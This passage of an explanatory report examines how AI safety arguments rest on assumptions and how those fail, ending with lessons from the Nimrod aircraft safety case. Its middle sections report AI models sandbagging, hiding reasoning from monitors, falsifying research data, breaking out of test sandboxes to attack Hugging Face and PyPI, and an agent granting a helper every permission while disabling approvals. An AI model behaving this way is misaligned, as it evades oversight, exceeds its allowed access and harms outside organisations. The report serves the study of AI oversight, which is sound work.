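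**If R ⊆ M and M ⊆ S, then R ⊆ S.**

The proof establishes that M ⊆ S, meaning that M is contained in S. The model can be arbitrarily vague, provided it never excludes something that could really happen. For example, it might specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, without predicting the temperature.

This answers the demand for exact simulations well, but a vaguer model makes the proof harder, as it would for the kind of bridge proof that Kosoy defended against Shah. A model in which people may react to a chatbot's answers in any way is certainly vague enough to be true, but under that model no useful chatbot could meet a specification against manipulating people. One critic asked Ammann how anybody would construct a suitable model of human psychology, and the mathematics of sets doesn't help with that.

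Ammann also wants a monitor that compares what happens with what the model predicts and switches to a simpler backup system if they differ. In one design, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover a couple of steps from now, not that the advanced AI is always safe. The coding-agent company could do something similar by allowing only changes that a backup can reverse. This would help with deleted data but not with leaked passwords, because a backup can't undo a leak.

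Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee is conditional and a monitor can check whether its conditions still hold. A critic who had attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted was therefore too harsh in objecting that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. The critic's stronger complaint was that supporters tend to discuss well-understood, closed systems when arguing that the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI when arguing that it is necessary.

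### Safe "modulo assumptions"

In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, David Manheim tried to show that the approach works for a narrower problem. A neural network drives the car, and simpler, verified code blocks any action that would break a set of formal driving rules. The code runs on a verified kernel, and the sensors' failure rates come from ordinary engineering tests. Manheim claims that such a car will rarely *cause* an accident, with a known upper limit on how often. It could still be in an accident if another driver ran into it.

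Commenters soon found conditions that Manheim hadn't stated. The road might be slippery, or the system might misread its layout. A car's braking distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. At 20 metres per second, a car that decelerates at 8 metres per second squared stops in 25 metres, but it needs 100 metres if ice reduces the deceleration to 2. A proof that assumes dry asphalt therefore doesn't show that the car keeps a safe distance on ice. Manheim replied that engineers already know how to deal with braking and weather, and that the formal paper behind the rules covers many of the other objections. One critic answered that the paper's case for pedestrian safety assumes that pedestrians follow the rules too.

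Manheim revised the post to exclude pedestrians who jump out in front of the car, along with lightning and meteors. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means "apart from". He also suggested measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. Manheim liked the idea and added the words to his title.

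The new name is more accurate, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. Dietterich still thinks that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because a car will meet things that its perception system can't recognise as new. Manheim accepts this in general and defends only the narrower claim about causing accidents. That claim's usefulness depends on which assumptions remain. Excluding meteors barely weakens it, but a proof that assumes pedestrians behave predictably leaves out one of the main reasons to want a safe car.

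### A safety case based on debate

A proof can also be about how developers train an AI, rather than what it does afterwards. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by inventing results. People may not be able to judge the agent's work directly, so the developer trains it in a game in which one copy, the *prover*, breaks an answer into smaller claims, and another, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each claim is true. At the end, simulated human judges decide whether the small claims are true.

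The safety case has four main claims. The agent has learned to play the game well; playing well means giving correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases; continued training keeps that fraction small during use; and the few remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm. The argument depends on five assumptions:

| Assumption | What its negation describes |
|---|---|
| Exploration guarantees | The agent avoids trying some winning moves so that training won't reinforce them |
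| No obfuscated arguments | A debater wins with a false argument whose flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time |
| Stability | Small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims change the final answer |
| Good human input | The judges are wrong in a consistent direction, perhaps through a common bias |
| Low stakes | A few bad actions are enough to cause a disaster |

"Low stakes" has a mathematical meaning here. Let ρ be the largest loss any one decision can cause, k the delay before the developer retrains the agent, and T the number of decisions. If the training objective is perfect, the total loss compared with an aligned system can be kept to roughly ρk√T. The average loss per decision is then proportional to ρk/√T, which shrinks as the agent makes more decisions. This is reassuring if the worst a single decision can do is spoil an experiment, but not if it can release a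 dangerous program. Buhl and colleagues therefore put the research agent in a data centre with no outside connection, let it run for perhaps 12 hours at a time and then reset everything.

They did not know how to obtain exploration guarantees. They left the evidence blank for stability and for the claim that unexplored moves are the main thing that could stop training from succeeding, which they called "mostly a hunch". They thought nobody could yet make a strong argument from the sketch.

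The following month, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) supplied proofs for the assumption about obfuscated arguments. An honest prover can always win if it can break the question into solvable parts in a stable way. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using a similar amount of computing, even if the argument is unstable and obfuscated to hide its flaw.

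The first of these results still requires stability. Suppose an answer is right only if 20 independent claims are all true. If each claim has a 99% probability, the answer has a probability of about 82%. If the estimator lowers each claim to 97%, the answer's probability drops to about 54%. An argument in which many tests each add a little support is less fragile, because no single figure matters much. In this protocol, an unstable question gets no answer, so instability makes the agent less useful rather than less safe. The new theorem leaves unchanged the assumptions about exploration, human judges and low stakes, which would be the hardest to state mathematically.

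### When AI systems write the proofs

Proofs about software have been expensive partly because few people can write them. By late 2026, AI systems could write many machine-checked proofs that used to need a specialist. A company doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because the checker applies the same rules whoever wrote it.

How much effort AI could save by automating proofs depends on how much of the work is proving. Suppose proving takes 70% of the effort of verifying a system, and modelling and specification take the other 30%. If AI did all the proving, the total effort would fall by a factor of about three, leaving only modelling and specification. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proving but saw little sign that it would soon produce usable models of physics or biology, on which experts have already spent millions of hours. Ammann is more hopeful. She expects AI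 to help build world models, and to find mistakes in a specification by working out its surprising consequences.

Proofs that are easy to produce also make a weak specification more dangerous. If developers reward an AI for writing code that passes verification, it may leave out anything the specification doesn't require, such as IronFleet's protection against repeated requests. An AI with hidden aims could also send information through its choice among correct programs. If 1,024 programs are acceptable, its choice can convey 10 bits. Ammann proposes proving that only one solution is acceptable, so the AI can only give that solution or decline. But ordinary software has an enormous number of acceptable versions, so she also suggests limiting the choice instead of eliminating it.

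Recent work suggests that world models remain a serious difficulty. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to show that a model is safe to rely on. An error in the model's observations or memory can lead to an unsafe decision and can persist when the model is updated. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents should learn models whose errors people can measure and whose behaviour they can analyse formally. The paper points to early results for parts of this proposal but presents the whole as a vision.

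Making proofs easier to produce helps with closed software systems, where the model and the specification can be small enough for people to check. The coding-agent company could ask for a proof that no change to the agent's permissions takes effect until two named people approve it. The specification fits in a sentence, and the relevant software might be a few hundred lines long. Such a proof would support both the test results and the barrier, but the company would still have to assume that the two people read what they approve.

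## Testing the assumptions that AI safety arguments depend on

A proof can cover a few hundred lines of software around an AI agent, but developers have to check most assumptions about the agent itself by experiment. Five of these recur in AI safety arguments:

- The model behaves in use as it behaved in tests.
- The tests brought out the model's full ability.
- The model's written reasoning shows what drives its behaviour.
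- The test environment is isolated from the outside world.
- The system people use is the one the developer assessed.

Since 2025, AI companies have published evidence against all five, much of it about their own models.

### Behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

This assumption can fail because the tests are too short. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warned in November 2026 that a model's answers to single prompts may not show how it behaves over a whole conversation. For example, a user might gradually present a romance scam as helping a widowed relative find a wealthy partner, and each question could look harmless by itself. Anthropic recommends simulating the whole conversation and failing the model if any response is inappropriate.

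Longer tests don't help if the model behaves better because it recognises that it is being tested. The ability to tell a test from real use is called *evaluation awareness*. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. A year later Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable public model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's written reasoning showed awareness of the evaluation in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning effort. At a lower setting the rate was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. The 2025 figures come from different tests, so the two sets of results don't form a single trend.

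It is hard to say how much this distorts the results. In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research project, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100. Suppose a model recognises the test in a share *a* of runs and always behaves well in those. If it misbehaves at rate r in the others, then

**r = measured rate / (1 − a)**

With *a* at 50.6%, Astra's true rate would be about 0.34%. That is twice the measured rate but still far below 36%, so the test awareness Astra stated can't explain the improvement. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. If Astra had recognised 99% of the runs as tests, the true rate could be 17%. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, partly because it had only three days for testing.

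Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often reasoned that the environment might be simulated, as it was. The result is less alarming if Astra attacks only when it correctly suspects a simulation, but the institute did not yet know whether it does.

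Developers can test the assumption before release by replaying real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models, removed the last turn of each conversation and had Astra write a new one. A language model simulated the replies from software tools. A judge that compared each replay with the original mistook the replay for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replays, 53% fewer than the 73 it flagged in Sol's.

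Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model voiced such awareness, the fall was about 57%. This is better evidence of improvement than Apollo's test because the tasks were real and voiced awareness was rarer. However, it applies mainly to use by OpenAI's staff, and the company cautions that outside customers use the model differently.

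Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about a model called Claude Mythos Preview, names monitored pilot use inside the company as the main protection against misleading tests. But a pilot exposes the company to the model before anyone knows how it behaves. Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky Mythos Preview was when it first deployed the model internally.

Anthropic also suppressed the internal activity that represents the model's awareness of being tested. If good behaviour had depended on that awareness, misbehaviour should have increased sharply. Cooperation with harmful instructions increased modestly, while deception and power-seeking changed little. That is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic had no direct evidence that the method would reveal a model that behaves well only in tests.

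After release, the most useful signpost that this assumption is failing is a higher rate of misbehaviour in real use than in the replays.

### Testing brought out the model's full ability

*Elicitation* is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. A model may fail a test because the testers chose poor prompts, or because it did badly on purpose, which is called *sandbagging*. In both cases, people may later discover an ability that, according to the safety argument, the model lacked.

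Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview shows how a developer can look for such a gap. In a test called SHADE-Arena, the model has to complete an ordinary task and a secret one without a monitor noticing the secret one. Anthropic searched for prompts that would help the model succeed and tested a version trained to refuse less. Neither raised the success rate much, so refusals probably didn't explain the low scores.

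Anthropic did not train the model on the secret tasks, so it could not rule out that the model was sandbagging for other reasons. The obvious way to train it on them would reward the model for fooling a monitor, and Anthropic expected this to produce unrealistically good results. It suggested instead training a model to have a hidden goal, then testing how well the model keeps that goal secret during ordinary work.

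A newer model scoring worse than an older one can be a sign of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Claude Opus 4.6 did better than the newer Mythos Preview on two tests of covert skills, which surprised Anthropic. The company thought sandbagging unlikely because Mythos Preview would have had to plan a believable pattern of failures without mentioning it in its reasoning. In one transcript from another test, however, Mythos Preview deliberately submitted a worse-scoring answer to look less suspicious. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to do badly, could evade even monitors designed to catch sandbagging. This weakens any argument that a monitor would have noticed sandbagging, though it doesn't show that Astra sandbags without being told to.

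Even an accurate measurement of ability becomes outdated when a better model appears. Part of the 2024 template by Goemans and colleagues depends on the model being less help to an attacker than a "cybersecurity apprentice" would be. OpenAI reports that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That part of the template can't be used for Astra, so a safety argument for such a model has to rely on its safeguards and behaviour.

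Anthropic has given up most of its inability arguments too. It believes that Mythos Preview may be able to do every task needed for the six routes to harm it considered, given enough computing power, no monitoring and the chance to retry. The company still argues that the model can't reliably do these tasks in secret. Its success rate on SHADE-Arena in runs with long written reasoning is still low, at about 3.8%, but that is up from about 0% for earlier models. The argument now depends heavily on being able to read the model's reasoning.

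### Written reasoning shows what drives the model

Many current models write a *chain of thought* before they answer, and developers use other models to search it for signs of bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others, called this a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety.

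Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete account of its reasons. It defends the weaker claim that if a task is hard enough to need several steps of reasoning, a model can't do it well without writing those steps down. To test this, Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, which would have removed any code hidden in the wording. The model did just as well, so it seems to have relied on the plain meaning of its reasoning on those problems.

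The weaker claim offers protection only when a task requires written reasoning, and fewer and fewer tasks do. When OpenAI prevented its models from reasoning in writing, Astra could do many more tasks than its predecessors. The AI Security Institute's tests suggest that models may now manage tasks about ten times as long as before without written reasoning.

OpenAI also tests how much a monitor can learn from the chain of thought. In one kind of test, researchers add a hint to a question and ask the monitor whether the hint affected the answer. The monitor has to recognise both the answers that the hint affected and those it didn't. Monitors that read only the chain of thought generally did worse on Astra than on Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less, sometimes almost nothing. But in two sets of tests, the gap remained even when both models wrote equally long reasoning. A change to the question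 shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

A separate test measures how well models can control their own reasoning. Researchers ask for something odd, such as alternating capital and small letters throughout, and count how often the model complies. For reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, the results were:

| Model | Share of reasoning that followed the instruction |
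|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

A low score suggests that a model might also be unable to disguise its reasoning from a monitor. A safety argument could reasonably have used that premise for GPT-5.5, but the premise would have little support for Astra, two models later. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. This is also a claim about inability, so its strength depends on how hard the testers tried to elicit the skill.

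OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) points out that these findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. This is a fair caution, but Astra sometimes shortened its reasoning when it was told only that a monitor was present. In tests where researchers asked for secret sabotage, a specialised monitor that also saw the model's actions caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI's working monitor was less reliable and sometimes did not give an attempt a high enough priority to alert the security team. Actions also reveal little about sandbagging, because deliberate failure can look the same as genuine failure.

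The company doesn't know why Astra controls its reasoning so much better. It is fairly confident that it did not directly reward the model for how its reasoning looked, and it doesn't attribute the change to the model's architecture. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that lets a model repeat internal computation without writing anything down. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

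Training can accidentally damage this evidence. If the program that scores a model's answers during training has access to its chain of thought, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, whether or not it is accurate. Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to this program in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes (scored practice attempts). The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know how much the error had changed the models' reasoning.

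Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier, smaller error of the same kind in Opus 4.6. Redwood, an AI safety research group, argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after finding that error. According to a summary on Webull, an investment platform, Anthropic's August 2026 report estimates that the problem continued in two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, affecting at least 2.7% of episodes. Developers can test for this error by planting a distinctive phrase in the reasoning and checking whether it reaches the scoring program.

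These problems also affect the evidence about evaluation awareness, since testers usually detect awareness by reading the chain of thought. If a later model mentions tests less often, it may have become less suspicious, or it may just be writing less down.

### The test environment is isolated

Testers often run a model with fewer safeguards than the customer version has, to find out what it can do. They rely on a *sandbox*, a sealed-off computer environment, to prevent harm. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests.

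OpenAI wrongly assumed that agents without permission to use the internet or communicate with each other could do neither. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents in training had been doing both since May. In July, testers relied on the agents being isolated when they ran a difficult cybersecurity evaluation with reduced safeguards. Agents from that evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers.

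Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that there were several signposts, and that OpenAI missed some and failed to act on others. In late May, an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the unauthorised message board. On 4 July, the agents' activity took down a shared internal service. The security team repaired it and the evaluations resumed, but the leaders handling the problem did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. By 8 July, the agents had regained internet access and a way to communicate. OpenAI's security alerts did not lead staff to the activity until 19 July.

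Much of the harm fell on Hugging Face, where the agents ran code on dozens of servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI locked away the research model mainly responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs. It later wrote that a significant number of training and evaluation jobs were still paused until it could move them to more secure environments. The company says its customers' data was not affected.

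The agents' communication also broke the assumption that failures are independent, which is similar to line 4 of the coding-agent argument. An agent that found a way out could tell the others, so one failure made others more likely. Testers who estimate the chance of an escape by studying agents working alone will underestimate it for agents that can share discoveries.

The incident also suggests that a test of a sandbox's isolation should include some tasks that may be impossible, because an agent has little reason to look for a way out when its tasks are easy. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board.

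After the incident, OpenAI planted a forbidden target near some of its hardest tasks. Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. That is encouraging evidence about Astra's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the sandbox would contain an agent that tried to leave. To test the sandbox, a developer has to make an agent try to leave a copy of the environment that isn't connected to anything real. OpenAI says it is investing in automated tests that use its own models to simulate attacks.

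Anthropic's failures had a simpler cause. The testers wrongly assumed that the test environment was cut off from the internet. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three models had breached three real organisations during these misconfigured evaluations. In the incident that most worried Anthropic, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. According to Anadolu, the package ran on 15 systems.

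Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic found clear evidence in the environment that it was not, and the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make the real setting more obvious, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. So a developer shouldn't dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model wrote that the test wasn't real.

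Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most of the training has resumed, but some environments stayed paused until staff could review them by hand.

### The assessed system is the deployed one

A safety argument may be correct about the system that testers examined but provide little evidence about the one people are using. The system can change after testing, even before release. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra, so its results apply to the released model only if the last changes made no important difference. Later changes to Anthropic's Mythos Preview seem to have helped, since all the severe incidents the company saw involved earlier versions.

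A new tool can also bring out behaviour that no test revealed. Anthropic deliberately trained a model to put flaws into code only after several sessions that shared a memory file, and its alignment audit missed this behaviour. Anthropic noted that such a model would do no harm as its staff currently used models, but might start to if they introduced a new tool or new software around it. Always-on agents are one such change. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, and by the end of the month it had added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", which are always-on agents that run on Astra.

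Sometimes an agent itself changes the conditions that a safety argument assumes. In one of OpenAI's replays, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would repair failing tests. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off the requirement to approve each action. An assessment of Astra with limited permissions would not cover that helper.

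The safeguards may also be missing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters against helping with biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the models through these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges. According to Webull's summary, Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the same report, also lists a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

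A simple test would have revealed the missing filters. For each route to the model, testers send a harmless request that the filters should block and check whether the filters block it. Developers should repeat this after each change to the system. They can also record the model version, tools and permissions used in testing, and automatically compare them with those in the running system. If anything differs, someone has to decide whether the old results still apply.

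### Assumptions that nobody had written down

Some of these assumptions failed after developers had stated them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a safety argument from early that year, included the claim that there was little significant contamination in Anthropic's alignment assessment. The training error disclosed in April affected Opus 4.6, one of the models the report covered. Readers could see which claim the error had weakened, but nobody knew the error's effect, so it didn't prove the claim false. OpenAI's measurements of how well models control their reasoning worked better, because they revealed the change before Astra's release.

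Writing down a safety argument also lets outsiders reject it. METR, which evaluates frontier models, examined Anthropic's argument that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported that conclusion.

Other assumptions seem to have been built into settings and habits without anyone stating them. OpenAI had not enabled communication between many of its agents, but that didn't show that they couldn't communicate. Anthropic's filters worked where they ran, but a safety argument based on them also depended on their running everywhere. People were unlikely to test these assumptions while they looked like facts about the system. OpenAI took almost two months to act fully on the first signs of its problem, and the gap in Anthropic's filtering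 lasted eleven months.

Besides being stated, each assumption needs a test that could show it to be false and someone who will act on the result. Anthropic intended to keep the chain of thought away from its scoring programs, yet an error that exposed it to them persisted through the training of several models.

| Assumption | Test before deployment | Signpost | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
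| Behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use | Replay real tasks and run a monitored pilot | Misbehaviour is more common in use than in tests | Astra voiced evaluation awareness in 9.6% of replays and 50.6% of Apollo's samples at maximum effort |
| Testing brought out the model's full ability | Improve the prompts, reduce refusals and train on the task where this is realistic | A newer model scores worse than an older one, or users achieve what testers could not | Astra can sandbag without detection when told to, and Anthropic could not rule out sandbagging by Mythos Preview |
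| Written reasoning shows what drives the model | Paraphrase the reasoning, remove it, and ask the model to disguise it | Reasoning becomes shorter, or the model controls it better | Control rose from 1.7% to 60.9% over three OpenAI models |
| The test environment is isolated | Make agents try to escape from a disconnected copy, using some impossible tasks | Any connection or message that nobody authorised | The assumption failed at both OpenAI and Anthropic |
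| The assessed system is the deployed one | Check the safeguards on every route to the model, and repeat the tests after changes | The running version, tools or permissions differ from the list | Anthropic's filters were missing from one route for eleven months |

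## How safety arguments mislead their authors and reviewers

A safety case can list the hazard that later kills people and still reassure everyone who relies on it. This happened with the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF). On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case, finished in March 2005, included the fire hazard but left it unresolved.

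### The Nimrod safety case

Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the inquiry, published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the review's summary, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct low in the fuselage. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic system to put it out.

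The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the safety case, a project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third, and the company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. According to the review, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The same reliance on a track record failed for Ariane 5 and Challenger. The Nimrod's record was also weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. The first Nimrod entered service in 1969, and British Aerospace fitted the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, so roughly twenty of those years provided no evidence about that equipment. The RAF had also been flying the ageing fleet harder since the late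 1990s.

Haddon-Cave found failures at almost every stage:

- BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire caused by the duct, was among them.
- At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open.
- QinetiQ approved the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports, and the ministry's team did not read them carefully.
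- The ministry's team later classed H73 as "Tolerable".

A duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, four months before the safety case was complete. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base might have objected, but Haddon-Cave reports that they had no part in writing the safety case and that very few knew it existed.

Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep safety cases but write them itself, with maintenance staff and operators playing a major role. Each type of aircraft would have one short document and one register of risks. He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", to remind authors that their job was to manage risk rather than assume safety. In *Nimrod Review*, a statement from December 2009, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new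 approach to safety cases.

Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry reviewed the new name, "risk cases", and rejected it. MAA's *MASSC*, the military aviation regulator's manual, still uses the term "safety cases". But the manual has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod review, and ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, includes the review's list of shortcomings in safety cases in its guide for inspectors.

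Long safety cases that few people read were a problem before the loss of XV230, and they still are. Several years earlier, at the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector complained that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" without checking what happened on the ground. Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation* reports that offshore safety cases are now 400 to 800 pages long, and that very few of the workers they protect will ever read one.

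### Faults in three real arguments

Careful authors can also write bad arguments. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for *fallacies*, or faulty steps of reasoning, in real safety cases. They found eight publicly available cases and chose three that readers without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers read each case independently, then agreed on which of their objections were sound.

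| Safety case | What the reviewers read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Different fallacies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letting aircraft over Europe fly closer together vertically | Nine pages of diagrams | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Burying radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 pages of text | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Running Europe's air traffic control as one system | Two pages of diagrams | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The last column counts a fallacy once if both reviewers found it. It leaves out one of reviewer A's objections to the waste argument, because the reviewers later decided the reasoning was valid.

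The reviewers agreed less than one might expect. In the first safety case, the author repeated one bad inference many times, and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few, which explains part of the difference in the reviewers' counts. But 13 of the 29 fallacies were of other kinds, and the reviewers had none of those in common. A company that relies on a single reviewer will probably miss many fallacies.

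Two-thirds of the fallacies in the first safety case were irrelevant reasons. For example, one claim was that there was enough evidence to show that the flight crews' training design was valid. Only one of the four supporting statements was about validity. The other three were that somebody had specified various parts of the training, but a fully specified course can still teach the wrong things.

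The air traffic control argument covered each region of Europe separately and left out the handover of aircraft between controllers in neighboring regions. A handover might break the safety rules even if both regions follow them. Greenwell and colleagues call this *fallacious composition*: inferring that a whole system has a property because its parts do, without considering how the parts interact.

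The waste argument was the most convincing of the three, but it contained no evidence for its claim to treat uncertainty cautiously. It also depended on the assumption that people who might disturb the waste would have technology at most moderately better than today's, although the site is supposed to meet its safety requirements for ten million years. Greenwell and colleagues admit that this assumption would be hard to avoid.

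The study looked at three safety cases, chosen partly because they were easy to follow, so it can't show how common such faults are. The two about air traffic were also preliminary. The review covered only the reasoning, so it doesn't show that any of the three systems was unsafe.

Greenwell and colleagues then combined five general catalogues of fallacies into a list of 33 for safety arguments, sorted into eight groups. Here is how each group might appear in the coding-agent argument:

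| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | The author defines a serious action as one that the checker reports, then claims that the checker notices every serious action |
| Diversion | Forty pages about the agent's programming skill surround one sentence about what it can delete |
| Irrelevant appeal | The agent must be safe because other large companies use it |
| Mathematical fallacy | The testers choose 30,000 easy tasks, and the author applies the result to hard ones |
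| Unsupported assertion | The author claims that the agent can cause no other kind of harm because nobody has found one, when nobody has looked |
| Anecdote | The agent once refused to delete a database, so it will always refuse |
| Missing evidence | The agent is safe and the email system is safe, so the agent is safe with access to email |
| Misleading language | "Approved" means in one line that a colleague read the change, and in another that a colleague clicked a button |

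The fifth example would not be a fallacy if someone had searched thoroughly for other kinds of harm and found none. The same applies when an AI developer reports that it found no evidence of some dangerous behaviour.

Greenwell and colleagues left deliberate deception off their list because they assumed that safety arguments don't contain any. The Nimrod handover shows that a reviewer can't rely on that assumption. They also left out wishful thinking, since an author is very unlikely to write "this is true because we want it to be". A reviewer has to infer it from what the author didn't investigate.

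### Why arguing for safety invites confirmation bias

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for and believe evidence that fits what one already thinks. Leveson, who developed STPA, has argued that safety cases encourage it, because someone who has to show that a system is safe will mostly look for evidence that it is. Haddon-Cave similarly criticized military safety cases as self-fulfilling prophecies. He was also wary of GSN diagrams, because the author starts by writing the desired answer in the top box.

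An author can mislead readers this way without reporting anything false. Suppose a safe system has a 95% chance of looking safe in any one analysis, and an unsafe system has a 50% chance. On the measure of evidence that Bloomfield and Rushby favour, where 0 means worthless and 1 means very strong, one favourable analysis scores

**(0.95 − 0.50) / (0.95 + 0.50) ≈ 0.31**

Now suppose the author runs five independent analyses and reports only a favourable one. An unsafe system has a 97% chance of producing at least one favourable result in five attempts, and a safe system is almost certain to. The score falls to about 0.02, so the reader learns almost nothing from the reported result, even though it is accurate. A reviewer therefore needs to know how many analyses the author ran as well as the reported result.

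The usual safeguard against bias is to require someone to argue the other side. Authors can do some of this themselves by searching for defeaters, but they may choose only the ones they can answer. A reviewer assigned to argue against the system would write the strongest case that it is unsafe, and the author would have to reply before anyone decided whether to use it. Haddon-Cave cites Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at York, who warned that organisations need people who can challenge a safety case's assumptions as well as people who can write one, and that the challengers are too often missing.

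Independent reviewers don't always check the evidence. QinetiQ, the Nimrod's independent adviser, approved reports it had not read. Writing a case against the aircraft would have been harder to fake, because someone would have had to read the reports to find the worst hazards. This method can still fail if a reviewer who depends on the developer for future work writes a weak objection, or if one who earns a reputation by objecting exaggerates. Whoever makes the decision should therefore read both sides and not just count the objections.

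### Whether safety cases work

Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, and he believed that a careful one would have saved XV230. He had studied the accident closely, but that belief is a judgement about what would have happened to one aircraft.

Better evidence is hard to get. Inquiries only investigate accidents that happened, so they miss any that safety cases prevented. Industries that require safety cases also have inspectors, training and engineering standards, so a good safety record doesn't show which of these produced it. Buhl and colleagues recommend safety cases for AI but acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

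Existing research relies heavily on practitioners' reports. In a review sponsored by NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 publications and interviewed about a dozen practitioners. They listed the claimed benefits of safety arguments and the evidence for and against each. The review is a useful guide to what people believe about safety cases, but interviews can't show how often a system would have failed without one.

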